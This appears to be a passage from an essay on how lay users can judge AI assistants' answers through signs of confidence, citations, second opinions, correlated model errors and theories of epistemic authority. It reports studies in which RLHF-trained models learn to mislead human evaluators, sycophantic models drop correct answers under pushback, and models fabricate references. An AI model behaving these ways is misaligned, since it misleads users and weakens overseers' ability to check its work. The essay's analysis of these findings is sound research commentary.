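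Magnus is therefore too pessimistic if he thinks a model's expressions of doubt can never track its accuracy. Developers can make a model say "I'm not sure" more often when it is likely to be wrong, but a user can't tell from one answer whether they have done so.

### Length and detail

Steyvers and colleagues also found that longer explanations made people more confident even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. In the legal experiments, however, people preferred the model's answers, which averaged 124 words, to the lawyers', which averaged 170. Extra explanation for the same answer seems to mislead people because it looks like extra support.

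Detail is a reasonable sign of honesty in a human witness, because someone who invents a detail has to remember it and risks contradiction. A language model produces an invented detail in the same way as a true one. Each detail is also another claim that could be false. If each claim has a 3% chance of being wrong, the hypothetical figure used earlier, and errors are independent, going from ten claims to twenty raises the chance of at least one error from 26% to 46%. The extra claims may not matter to the tenant's decision, but they give him no reason to trust the answer more.

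### Displayed reasoning

Many assistants now show something that looks like their reasoning. A reasoning model generates intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before its final answer. This lets it do more computation and often improves accuracy. Users may see that text, a summary of it by a smaller model, or only a label such as "analysing". Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues observe in *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models* that even without labels, a pause before an answer can feel as though the system is thinking.

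Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues argue in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) that displayed reasoning encourages people to defer to a system when they shouldn't. Steps such as "I initially assumed X, but on reflection" make the system seem to think. That alone wouldn't make people defer, since they would ignore advice on drug doses from many people they know. They defer only if the system also seems better placed than they are to find the answer, and common beliefs about machines as precise and objective give that impression.

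The displayed text also doesn't always describe how the model reached its answer. Even when it does, the steps it describes may have led to a wrong answer.

Lack and colleagues ran no experiment, and they concede that evidence about general use is largely anecdotal. The experiments they cite come mostly from medicine and often concern other kinds of explanation. Xu and colleagues studied the diagnosis of skin conditions and found that explanations, including some from language models, made laypeople more inclined to follow the AI uncritically, while experienced doctors were better at resisting its mistakes. In another study, some clinicians saw an AI explanation that contradicted known medical facts and concluded that the model must know something they didn't. Lack and colleagues also cite evidence that specific explanations can make people more likely to follow wrong recommendations.

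From this they conclude that developers should actively discourage people from asking models for reasons. That goes too far for a lay user. Displayed reasoning is poor evidence that an answer is right, but it can reveal errors. A tenant in Oregon who reads "since the tenancy is in Ohio" can spot the false premise without any legal knowledge, and the final answer alone might not have shown it. He should check what the reasoning says about his own situation, which he is well placed to judge, and not trust the rest merely because it looks orderly.

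### Citations

Few people follow an answer's references, though being able to do so makes a reference look like better evidence than a confident tone. Lack and colleagues report that fewer than 1% of searchers who see Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, click through to the source. They also cite an experiment by Ding and colleagues in which citations increased people's trust even when the citations were random and unrelated to the answer.

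Tiller and colleagues asked the five chatbots for scientific references, according to CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*. The references averaged 40% for completeness, and no chatbot produced a fully accurate list. An incomplete reference may still be real, so the score doesn't show how many were invented.

Newer models still fabricate references. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* found that between 18.2% and 50.0% of ChatGPT-5.2's references in answers about rosacea, a skin condition, were fabricated, as were between 10.0% and 58.3% of DeepSeek-V3.2's. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no specific references for 70% of the questions. A user who judges answers by whether they cite sources would probably rate Claude's lower for this, even though a missing reference is less misleading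 than a fabricated one.

A reference is weak evidence if the user has not opened it. It becomes much stronger evidence once the user opens it and finds that it supports the claim, because an invented reference would fail that check.

### Professional vocabulary

The model's legal advice was harder to read than the lawyers'. It averaged 72 ("very difficult") on Lix, a measure based on word and sentence length, while the lawyers' advice averaged 57 ("difficult"). Schneiders and colleagues suggest that people may have mistaken complexity for quality. They didn't test this, and the two sets of texts also differed in length, structure and hedging, any of which could explain the preference.

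Difficult language is common in medical answers too. In the *BMJ Open* audit, all five chatbots wrote on average at a level suited to a college graduate, which suggests that their good and bad answers were both hard to read. The four newer assistants in the wrist study also wrote above the sixth-grade level that the researchers wanted for patients. If the saver finds an answer full of terms such as "commutation" and "drawdown", she learns only that the model can write like a pension adviser. The vocabulary also makes it harder for her to notice an implausible claim, which is one of the few checks she has.

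### How training can make wrong answers more convincing

Post-training may make these signs less reliable, because it favours the answers that human raters prefer. Raters who can't tell whether an answer is right have to go by how it looks. Suppose a rater who doesn't know housing law compares two replies to the tenant, a wrong one that firmly states a five-day deadline and a right one that explains why the deadline is uncertain. The rater may well choose the wrong one, and training on that choice makes the model slightly more likely to write that way.

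This can happen without anyone intending it. A model can get higher ratings by being right more often or by being more convincing, and on hard questions being convincing may be easier. A sign that used to accompany good answers then becomes common in bad ones too, so the ratio that measures its usefulness falls towards 1. The raters are like the buyers in Brewer's market for demeanour.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested how reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) affects people's ability to judge a model's work. People had three to ten minutes to judge a model's answers to questions about a long text, or its computer programs. After RLHF, the models were better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. People accepted wrong answers about 24 percentage points more often, and incorrect programs about 18 points more often.

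The models were small by current standards and the evaluators were short of time, so these figures don't apply to a current medical assistant. But the experiment shows that the effect can happen without anyone intending it. Developers can avoid some of it by rewarding results that a computer can check, such as whether a program runs, but a computer can't check whether a pension transfer was wise. Newer models could also make fewer mistakes while the remaining ones become harder to spot. The wrist study found few errors but didn't test whether a patient would have noticed them.

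### Signs that are hard to produce when the answer is wrong

A sign is trustworthy if wrong answers rarely show it. Suppose again that half of an assistant's answers are right, and that the user opens the cited source and finds clear support for 80% of the right answers but only 10% of the wrong ones (these figures are also invented). An answer that passes this check has about an 89% chance of being right (0.80 / (0.80 + 0.10)). Opening the source helps because a model can easily produce something that looks like a citation but can't add a nonexistent rule to an independent court website.

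A specific prediction that the user can check works in the same way. Santoso's mother could test whether she was having a hypertensive crisis, as suggested, by measuring her blood pressure. A vague prediction, such as "you might feel unwell for a while", would have come true under almost any diagnosis. Even a correct prediction mainly supports the claim it tests, because a chatbot that is right about one thing may be wrong about the next.

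Correcting the user is a weaker sign, but still a useful one. An assistant that merely goes along with its user would have repeated the wrong name for the traffic law, so the correction suggests that it was doing more than agreeing. The correction could itself be invented, so the user should look it up.

People can also face consequences for being confidently wrong. Schneiders and colleagues point out that lawyers hedge partly because they have to worry about their reputation, their licence and negligence claims. If a lawyer who usually hedges tells the tenant flatly that he has five days, the lawyer's confidence is some evidence that the answer is right, because a mistake could damage the lawyer's career. An assistant has no licence to lose, and its confidence is informative only if it varies with accuracy. The tenant can run a crude test by asking something the assistant could not know,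 such as what time the landlord taped up the notice. If it answers confidently, he has good reason to disregard its tone from then on. An admission that it doesn't know is much weaker evidence that its tone is reliable, since the question was easy to recognise as unanswerable.

The woman with the headache has no such test for a reassuring answer. She can't check for bleeding around her brain at home, and a normal blood pressure reading wouldn't rule it out. Wrong advice could come with a calm tone, a careful explanation and three references to neurology journals, so none of these is a reason to wait until morning.

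## Getting a second opinion from another AI or a professional

The woman with the headache could ask a second AI assistant in under a minute. If it also tells her to wait until morning, she will probably feel surer of the advice. Whether she should feel surer depends on how likely the second assistant was to agree with the first if the first was wrong.

### When agreement adds evidence

Goldman describes a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. A thousand followers add no evidence beyond the guru's own word, although each is exactly as reliable as he is. Similarly, hearing a rumour from four people who repeat it uncritically gives no more reason to believe it than hearing it once.

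Goldman proves the point with Bayes' rule. Suppose the tenant already knows that lawyer X thinks his eviction notice is valid. If he then learns that lawyer Y agrees, the odds that X is right should change by this factor:

P(Y agrees | X is right) / P(Y agrees | X is wrong)

If Y copies X, Y is certain to agree whether X is right or wrong, so Y's agreement doesn't change the odds that X is right. The same holds if Y follows X only 40% of the time, as long as that rate doesn't depend on whether X is right. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector. Y's agreement counts as evidence only if Y is less likely to agree when X is wrong. That can happen because Y reached the answer separately, as a second eyewitness would, or because Y checked X's reasons for problems X had missed.

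The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that people may treat experts as independent until they learn otherwise. Goldman disagreed, because people in the same field often learn from the same third parties, even if they never influence each other. The same worry applies to AI assistants, since developers train them in similar ways on overlapping text.

David Coady thinks Goldman dismisses copied opinions too quickly. In *When experts disagree* (2007), he argues that Goldman's principle is not true in general, and gives a qualified defence of siding with the view that more experts hold. Alexandra (2014), reviewing Coady's book *What to Believe Now*, explains his appeal to meta-expertise, the ability to tell who the experts are. Most climate scientists may rely on a few colleagues for some finding, but they are good at judging whom to rely on, so their acceptance is evidence that those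 colleagues know what they are doing.

Jennifer Lackey goes further and argues that dependent opinions have some value when the people involved are equally rational and well informed. Barnett's *Belief Dependence* explains her argument with a logic exam in which Chad copies Beth's answer. Chad's agreement adds something if he double-checked the answer, or at least made sure that Beth was good at logic. Lackey accepts that it adds nothing if he copied her blindly, but she attributes this to his being irrational, and therefore not Beth's equal as a thinker.

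Barnett replies with an example in which everyone is rational. Dawn tells the sex of chickens from their head movements, and millions of other people tell it from their strut. Both methods are 90% reliable. If Dawn thinks a chicken is female and the millions think it is male, an onlooker should consider the two answers about equally likely, because the millions are all using one method. In Barnett's view, an opinion adds nothing if the onlooker could have predicted it with certainty from the opinions they already had.

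Coady and Lackey are right that a careful copier can add evidence, but Goldman's formula seems to allow for this. Someone who checks a source before copying it is more likely to agree with a good source than with a bad one, so the factor in the formula is above 1. Barnett's chicken example applies better to chatbots. If millions of people asked the same model the same question and got the same answer, it would still be the answer of one method.

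### Two assistants that are each wrong 10% of the time

Suppose assistants A and B answer a yes/no question, such as whether a tenant's notice is valid, and each is wrong 10% of the time. The value of their agreement depends on how often B is wrong when A is wrong.

| B is wrong when A is wrong | Both right | Both wrong | They disagree | Chance that an agreed answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
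| 10% of the time (independent errors) | 81% | 1% | 18% | 98.8% |
| 60% of the time | 86% | 6% | 8% | 93.5% |
| Always (all errors shared) | 90% | 10% | 0% | 90% |

The last column shows how often A and B are right when they agree. If their errors are independent, this is 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.01), or 98.8%, so agreement lowers the chance that A is wrong from 10% to 1.2%. If B shares 60% of A's errors, agreement lowers it only to 6.5%.

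If the two assistants disagree, the tenant's confidence in A should drop from 90% to 50%, because equally reliable assistants are equally likely to be right when they disagree. Disagreement would expose nine out of ten of A's mistakes if the assistants' errors were independent, but four out of ten if B shared 60% of A's mistakes.

Comparing two assistants' answers is less reliable for yes/no questions, because two wrong answers will always match. If the tenant asks how many days he has, two wrong assistants could give different numbers, and he would notice. Agreement on an open question is therefore stronger evidence, unless something leads both assistants to the same wrong answer.

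### How often different models make the same mistake

The 60% in the table is close to a recent measurement. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested three models from different companies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, on choosing the better response in each of 400 pairs. The models were right 91–93% of the time. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical errors. If two models are each wrong 8% of the time, a correlation of 0.56 means that when one is wrong, the other is also wrong about 60% of the time.

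The three models together provide as much evidence as 1.4 independent ones, by Hossain and colleagues' measure. A majority vote among the three was right 68% of the time on a second set of 300 pairs, below their average score of 71%.

Choosing a second AI from a different company didn't seem to help much. Across six leading models, errors correlated at 0.42 between companies and 0.40 among three of Google's Gemini models. The leading models' errors correlated much less with those of small models that anyone can download (0.07), but the small models were right only about two-thirds of the time. On the yes/no question, if A and a small model agreed, their answer would be about 93% likely to be right, almost the same as if A and a second leading assistant agreed. The small model would also disagree with A about 35% of the time, and when it did, A would usually be right.

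The task in this study was judging responses, which is quite different from medical or legal work. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the tenant's situation. It tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions without web access. When several models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

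Manrique and colleagues conclude that majority voting doesn't help, which is true for someone who knows which model is best. The average model in their test scored about 75%, so a user who picked one at random would have done better to go with the majority. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but a lay user has no way to tell which one.

Better models can still make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong options at random. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even after the researchers accounted for some models having the same developer.

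People's errors seem to overlap less than AI models' errors do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. It cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The gap is large, but its size is uncertain because the human figures come from other studies with other questions.

These studies may make the problem look somewhat worse than it is, because some apparent errors are probably mistakes in the tests. *From Small to Large* (2026) found 107 medical questions on which all twelve of its models were marked wrong. One question referred to a figure that was missing from the dataset. In another, every model chose to assess the patient and call for help, but the answer key listed checking the pulse. No clinician has reviewed the 107 questions, so nobody knows how many are faulty.

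Unanimous errors can also be rare. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that a panel of models was unanimous and wrong on six of 198 science problems, and counts only four of these as genuine errors. In all four, the models had followed the same convention or rule of thumb. Those four are 2% of all the problems. The error rate among unanimous answers is higher, because the panel did not always agree, but agreement was still a good sign that an answer was right on that test. Shared conventions may be a bigger danger for the tenant than they were there. If most of the text about eviction describes the usual way of counting days, and his court counts differently, two assistants may well make the same mistake.

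The user can also cause shared errors. If the woman leaves a symptom out of one conversation, she will probably leave it out of the other too.

### Asking the same assistant again

If a user asks the same assistant the same question twice, a matching answer adds very little evidence that the first was right. *Unanimously Wrong* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) sampled eight answers to each medical exam question from Qwen3-8B, a small model. All eight agreed on 59% of the questions, and 13.4% of those unanimous answers were wrong. On a harder, expert-level set, 79% of the unanimous answers were wrong.

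Larger models can be consistently wrong too. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed runs in which students had sampled 50 answers per question from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models. On hard science questions, in 77% of cases GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time, and 48% of those repeated answers were wrong. A smaller version was less consistent but slightly more accurate. GPT-4.1 is an old model and the questions were chosen to be difficult, so the 48% is not an estimate of the error rate on ordinary medical questions.

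Copies of a model don't correct each other much. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found that ten copies of one model carried about as much forecasting information as 1.4 independent forecasters. Together, the ten copies were right 67.6% of the time, which was no better than the 70.2% for a single copy.

If the assistant changes its answer, the user learns that the question is uncertain but not which answer is right. A small change in wording can change the answer. In Bean's study, two people described nearly the same headache, and GPT-4o recommended emergency care to only one of them. The same question can also get a different answer later, because companies update models without renaming them. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy on one set of rules rose from 89.7% in March 2026 to 98.5% in April, with no announced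 version change.

A user can also test an answer by disagreeing with it, but the assistant may give way because of sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or please the user at the expense of accuracy. *SycEval* (Fanous et al., 2025) tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on maths and medical questions, arguing for a wrong answer when the model was right and for the right answer when it was wrong. The models gave way in 58% of cases. They moved to a correct answer in about 44% of all cases and abandoned a correct answer in about 15%.

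These models may look good on balance, but the researchers knew the right answers and the woman doesn't. If the assistant correctly tells her to go to hospital and she questions this because she would rather stay at home, it might back down.

Asking for evidence against the answer is somewhat better. Wang and colleagues had their system search for documents that contradicted its unanimous answers and then answer again. Depending on the test, it changed 14.0–26.5% of the wrong answers and 3.3–5.5% of the right ones. If 13.4% of answers are wrong to begin with, and the system changes 20% of those and 4% of the right ones, an answer that stays the same still has about an 11% chance of being wrong, which is barely reassuring. When the answer changes, the original had about a 44% chance of being wrong, which is a good reason to ask someone else.

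A user who wants a second AI's opinion should therefore ask a different assistant, describing the facts without mentioning the first answer or hinting at what they hope to hear. Once both have answered, the user can show each assistant the other's reasons and ask it to look for mistakes. This way, the second assistant may add evidence in both of the ways Goldman describes.

### Letting two models argue

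Some researchers have tested whether non-experts pick the right answer more often when they see two models argue for opposite answers. They hope that a false claim is harder to defend when the other model's arguments can expose its flaws.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) asked people questions about stories they could not read. Two models that had read the story each defended one of two possible answers, and a tool marked which of their quotations were genuine. People chose the right answer 88% of the time after reading a debate, compared with 60% when they had only the question. Making the debaters more persuasive also made people's answers more accurate. This is encouraging because in Wen's experiment, where nobody argued the other side, the more convincing models misled people more.

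Much of the benefit probably came from the verified quotations. A judge who can't read the story can still see that one side is quoting a real passage, but the saver has no tool that marks which claims about her pension are genuine. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) found that debate helped when the debaters could see a text that the judge could not. On other tasks, debate had mixed results compared with the judge answering alone. The judges in that study were weaker language models, not people.

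In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman and colleagues (2025) used questions closer to everyday ones, asking people to judge disputed claims about COVID-19. Those who saw two AI advisers argue were about 10% more accurate than those who heard from only one. The benefit was much larger for people with mainstream views (about 15%) than for sceptics (about 5%), so debate may help people least when they start with a mistaken belief.

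In all three designs, one side is also guaranteed to be defending the truth, but when a user sets two assistants against each other, both may be wrong. If the tenant asks one assistant to argue that he has five days and another to argue that he has ten, the real answer could be three. He shouldn't assume the winning side is correct, but he may learn which points to check. For instance, if one side argues that the time runs from the date on the notice, he can ask the court whether it does.

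### Professionals who have seen the AI's answer

A doctor or lawyer can add evidence that no chatbot has. A doctor can examine a patient, order a brain scan and ask about details the patient left out. A housing lawyer can read a tenant's notice and may have appeared before the same judge. Because some of their knowledge comes from sources the assistant didn't use, they are less likely to make the same mistakes.

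A professional's opinion is less independent if they see the AI's answer first. Wang and colleagues cite a randomised trial by Qazi and colleagues (2026) in which wrong suggestions from a language model lowered doctors' diagnostic accuracy by 14 percentage points. The doctors had training in using AI and were free to ignore the suggestions.

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch and colleagues, 2023) found a larger effect among radiologists. In the study, 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms using suggestions presented as an AI system's, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced classified about 80% correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Even the most experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

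This can make a doctor's agreement worth no more than a second chatbot's. Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time and a radiologist responds to it as the most experienced group did. Suppose also, pessimistically, that all the radiologist's errors after a wrong suggestion repeat the AI's answer. The two then agree on a right answer in about 74% of cases and on a wrong one in about 5.5%, so an agreed answer is about 93% likely to be right, much like the result for the second assistant with 60% shared errors. Both experiments planted wrong advice, so they show what happens when the AI is wrong, not how often professionals are misled in practice.

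A user can avoid some of this by asking for the professional's opinion before mentioning the assistant's. If the two differ, the user should show the professional the assistant's answer and ask what is wrong with it. Users have less control over whether the professional consults an AI, but they can ask.

Regular AI use might also make professionals worse at working without it. The best-known evidence is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025), a study of four centres in Poland that introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. It compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the introduction and the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). All 19 doctors were experienced,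 with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

The study doesn't establish that AI made the doctors less skilled. It had no comparison group of centres that didn't adopt AI, so something else may have changed at the same time. Critics pointed to workload. The number of colonoscopies, including those done with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, and busier doctors may find less. The patients in the two periods may also have differed in ways the researchers could not adjust for. Still, a fall of six percentage points in three months would be alarming if AI caused it, so the study is a reason to look for the same effect elsewhere. But it concerns software that highlights spots on a live video, and a lawyer who reads a chatbot's draft may lose different skills or none.

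### Which second opinion to get

The woman needs a doctor. Her headache peaked within a minute, which is reason enough that she should call an ambulance or have someone take her to hospital. A second assistant could help her only by telling her to go. It would have only her own description to work from, and if it also told her to wait, it might be repeating the first assistant's mistake.

The tenant should take the notice itself to a housing lawyer or a legal aid office and ask what the deadline is before telling them the assistant's answer. While he waits for an appointment, it is worth asking a second assistant, which might disagree with the first. If it gives an earlier deadline, he should work to that one until someone has checked it. He still needs the appointment even if both assistants give the same deadline.

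The saver has time for several opinions, and the most valuable is probably from a pensions adviser who reads her scheme's documents and earns the same whether or not she moves the money. If she wants another, she should choose an adviser at a different firm and not mention what the first one recommended. If the two agree, that is good evidence of what she would give up by moving the money, because each can work that out from the documents. It is much weaker evidence of how the investment fund will perform over twenty years, since both may be relying on the same forecasts.

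## Deciding how much weight to give the answer and whether to act

Suppose the tenant asks an assistant whether his eviction notice is valid, and the assistant says it is. He had thought the notice was invalid, mostly because it looks hastily written. No lawyer can see him until next week, so he has to decide what to believe and do in the meantime.

Philosophers treat what to believe as a question about epistemic authorities, meaning sources substantially better placed than the user to reach the truth in some field. Jäger (2022) points out in *Epistemic Authority* that someone who is right 80% of the time wouldn't normally be an authority for someone who is right 78% of the time.

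### Replacing one's own reasons

Preemption is the view that an authority's verdict should replace the user's own reasons. Its best-known defender, Linda Zagzebski, adapted it from Joseph Raz's theory of political authority. In *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, Zagzebski (2014) holds that an authority's belief gives a person a reason to believe the same thing, and that this reason replaces the person's other reasons "and is not simply added to them". In her view, a person should defer in this way if she conscientiously judges that she is more likely to reach the truth by believing the authority than by working the question out herself.

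The user doesn't have to forget her own reasons. In *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, Lackey (2018) describes Zagzebski's example of a driver who stops at a red light because the law requires it. The driver still knows that she is in a hurry and that a ticket would be expensive, but she doesn't weigh either fact in deciding to stop.

The main argument for preemption concerns track records. Raz imagines someone who makes up his own mind first and then gives the authority's view some extra weight. He makes mistakes only as often as the authority when he agrees with it, but as often as before when he overrules it, so he would do better to follow it every time.

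The tenant's question shows how this works. Suppose that "valid" and "invalid" are equally likely beforehand, that the assistant is right about such notices 90% of the time and the tenant 60%, and that their errors are independent. (All the figures in this example are invented.) When they disagree, the chance that the assistant is right is:

(0.9 × 0.4) / (0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6) = 0.36 / 0.42 ≈ 86%

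He will be right 90% of the time if he always sides with the assistant, but only 84% if he sticks to his own view in one disagreement out of five, picked at random.

Zagzebski also cites experiments in which a light flashes green 75% of the time and the subject has to predict the next colour. Rats always choose green and are right 75% of the time. People choose green about 75% of the time, and if their guesses are unrelated to what comes next, they are right only 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²).

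### Weighing the verdict with one's own reasons

On the total evidence view, the user should weigh an authority's verdict together with their own reasons. Jennifer Lackey, Katherine Dormandy and Christoph Jäger all defend versions of this view. In the example, both views lead the tenant to believe that the notice is valid. They differ only in how confident he will be, which is 86% if he weighs his own opinion correctly and 90% if he sets it aside.

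This supports one of Lackey's replies to Raz. A person can follow an authority every time without replacing their own reasons, as long as the authority's word always outweighs them. The track record argument is therefore a good argument for deferring to a much more reliable source, but it doesn't show that people should disregard their own reasons.

The views also differ when the tenant and the assistant agree. Jäger's earlier *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015) presents this case as especially awkward for Zagzebski. If both think the notice is valid, the chance that they are right is 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.04), or about 93%, but a tenant who replaces his own reasons with the assistant's answer stays at 90%. Dormandy argues that an authority's word and a good reason of one's own together support a claim better than the authority's word alone.

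Preemptionists object that this counts the same reason twice if the authority has already considered it. Jäger finds it unclear how to spell the objection out, but the example suggests a way. The 93% figure assumes that the tenant's errors and the assistant's are independent. If the tenant got his opinion from the same housing guide that shaped the assistant's answer, their agreement adds less. That is a reason to give his opinion less weight, but not to ignore it. Lackey's *To Preempt or Not to Preempt* argues that, as a general policy, people should neither always add an authority's reasons to their own nor always replace their own reasons with the authority's.

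### A fact the assistant did not have

Raz assumes that there is "no other relevant information available". Suppose the tenant has some. The notice demands March's rent, but he has the landlord's receipt for it, dated before the notice, which he didn't mention to the assistant. Suppose also that a tenant is twenty times more likely to have such a receipt if the notice is invalid than if it is valid.

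If we ignore his hunch about the hasty writing, the odds that the assistant is right start at 9 to 1. The receipt changes them to 9 to 20, so he should lower his confidence that the notice is valid from 90% to 9/29, or about 31%. If he replaces all his reasons with the assistant's verdict, he should still be 90% confident, which is clearly wrong. Lackey makes the general point that following an authority except when its claim is highly doubtful would beat always following it.

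If a source is right 90% of the time, a layperson should conclude that its answer is probably wrong only if he has evidence that is more than nine times likelier if the answer is wrong than if it is right. His own contrary opinion, if he is right 60% of the time, is only one and a half times likelier. For a source that is right 99% of the time, the evidence would have to be more than 99 times likelier. Few of a layperson's reasons are that strong, which explains much of the appeal of preemption, the view that he should replace his own reasons with the expert's judgment instead of weighing them together.

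The tenant may also overestimate the strength of his own evidence. If the receipt were only three times more likely with an invalid notice than with a valid one, the assistant would still be 75% likely to be right. A tenant who badly wants to keep his home may treat that factor of three as a factor of twenty. Lackey quotes Paulina Sliwa's warning that someone who fears their judgement is biased can't assume that further deliberation will be any less so. Weighing the assistant's answer against his own evidence is better than replacing his judgement with that answer if he weighs them ideally, but it may not be if he is frightened.

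Preemptionists have a reply to the example of the tenant's receipt. According to Jäger, Constantin and Grundmann hold that a question leaves an authority's domain once the layperson has an equally good or better method of answering it. If an astronomer predicts that a comet will be visible to the naked eye, someone who looks up on a clear evening and sees nothing no longer has to defer. Jäger objects that, by the same reasoning, the astronomer would lose authority over anyone who did see the comet. The reply also solves only part of the tenant's problem. He can trust his own eyes on whether he has a receipt, but he still has to combine that fact with the assistant's verdict about the notice, which means weighing the two.

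It is often best to tell the source about such a fact. Jäger recounts a story from the philosopher Józef Bocheński, who as a trainee pilot carefully planned a flight at 9,500 feet. His instructor called this nonsense, told him to fly at 5,500 feet by another route, and gave no explanation. Bocheński complied without knowing whether the instructor had considered his reasons. The tenant is better placed because he can reread what he typed, and he can ask again in a new conversation and include the receipt.

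If the assistant takes the receipt into account and still concludes that the notice is valid, the user shouldn't give the receipt full weight again as evidence against that conclusion. But if the new answer never mentions the receipt, the user can't assume that the receipt affected the result.

### Answers that sound absurd

Suppose a doctor tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour for life. Zagzebski, who uses this example, thinks the patient can stop treating the doctor as an authority, because the patient trusts her belief that this is too many pills more than she trusts her judgement of the doctor. Lackey answers that the advice sounds absurd only in light of what the patient already believes, so in rejecting it she is weighing it against her own beliefs.

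Lackey seems right about this, but a lay user shouldn't rely too heavily on a sense of absurdity. *Preemptive Authority*, which defends preemption, points out that some outrageous expert judgements are true. A tenant who thinks he owes nothing may find it outrageous that he must pay the disputed rent into court, ignore the rule, and lose his home. According to Jäger, Grundmann suggests firmer grounds that a layperson can use: other authorities disagree, the authority has made a logical mistake, or the claim has false implications in another field.

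Lackey proposes that people treat experts as advisors and judge them partly by how well they explain, listen and respond to challenges. She gives the example of an oncologist who tells a patient he has pancreatic cancer, relying solely on a colleague's word. Lackey thinks the oncologist shouldn't assert the diagnosis flatly, even if it is correct and she knows it, because she couldn't answer the patient's questions. This standard works much less well for AI assistants, because they explain patiently whether or not they are right.

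### Whether an assistant can be an authority

Rico Hauswald calls AI systems that can play this role artificial epistemic authorities. Many accounts require an authority to have beliefs and share them through testimony, which would probably rule out machines. According to Bell, Hauswald observes that people already defer to things that have no beliefs or don't testify, and he revises the concept so that AI systems can count as authorities alongside people. According to a review of Zagzebski's *Epistemic Authority* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, her account was already broad enough to include thermometers and GPS systems.

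Ferrario, Termine and Facchini disagree. In *Experts or Authorities?* (2024), they deny that AI systems can have genuine expertise. According to *New Publication*, a summary by the University of Zurich's bioethics institute (IBME), they allow language models at most weak authority in certain contexts. In *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority* (2026), Majszak and Sartori reply to a different critic that a system can be a source of authority without being an expert. The tenant can leave this debate unsettled, because he only needs to know whether the assistant is much more reliable than he is on questions about eviction notices.

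### Lange's four tests

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, thinks the usual objections to preemption are stronger for AI. Users may assume that a system with an impressive record has already considered everything they know, and machines don't show the hesitation that can reveal a human expert's doubts. Lange's rule is to defer to a recognised artificial authority unless at least one of these conditions holds:

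1. The question lies outside the domain in which testers have validated the system.
2. There is evidence that the system is systematically biased or makes recurring errors.
3. A comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees.
4. The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

Lange presents this as a total evidence view, but it works more like preemption with exceptions. If none of the conditions holds, the user defers. This helps laypeople because they don't need to quantify how strong the receipt is. However, Lange offers no evidence that lay users can apply the four tests, and some are much harder than others.

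The tenant will struggle to check the first condition, because he would have to find out whether anyone had tested the assistant on his state's rules about eviction notices. If he can't find a relevant test, he should assume the assistant fails this condition.

Recurring errors are hard for him to detect because he rarely learns whether an answer was right. News reports and published tests can help.

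A user can easily see that two sources disagree, but it is harder to tell whether they are about equally reliable. If the user asks only AI assistants, they may all make the same mistake and agree on an answer that a lawyer would have disputed.

The fourth test is the most promising, since the tenant knows things about his case that he didn't type. But he has to realise that they matter. Many participants in Bean's study left out important symptoms, and the tenant may not know that the date on a receipt or how the notice reached him could change the answer. He can ask the assistant which facts would change its answer and check the list against his papers. The list may be incomplete, but he can answer questions about his own rent without legal training.

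Lange thinks few current systems qualify as authorities. To qualify, a system would need sustained accuracy in its domain, continuing checks on its reliability, and some way for users to notice when one of the four conditions applies. The closest examples are narrow medical imaging tools that have gone through clinical trials and leave doctors free to question odd results. By that standard, the tenant's general assistant isn't an authority.

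The assistant's answer is still evidence, but how strong is uncertain. If the assistant is right about such notices only 70% of the time, the chance that it is right when the tenant disagrees falls from 86% to 61%. He should still lean towards its answer, but with so little confidence that seeing the lawyer becomes much more important.

### When a check is worth its price

Someone can believe that an answer is probably right and still have good reason to check it. Suppose an assistant tells the saver that she would be better off moving her pension. She thinks there is a 5% chance that this is wrong, and a mistake would cost her £20,000. An adviser who charges £150 would catch 80% of such mistakes in time. (These figures are invented too.) She should pay for the check if its expected benefit is greater than its cost:

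chance of error × chance the check catches it × loss > cost of the check

0.05 × 0.80 × £20,000 = £800

The check is worth £800 to her and costs £150, so she should pay for it. She could reasonably skip it if the chance of error were below about 0.9%. She could also skip it if a mistake would cost her £3,000 instead, because the check would then be worth only £120.

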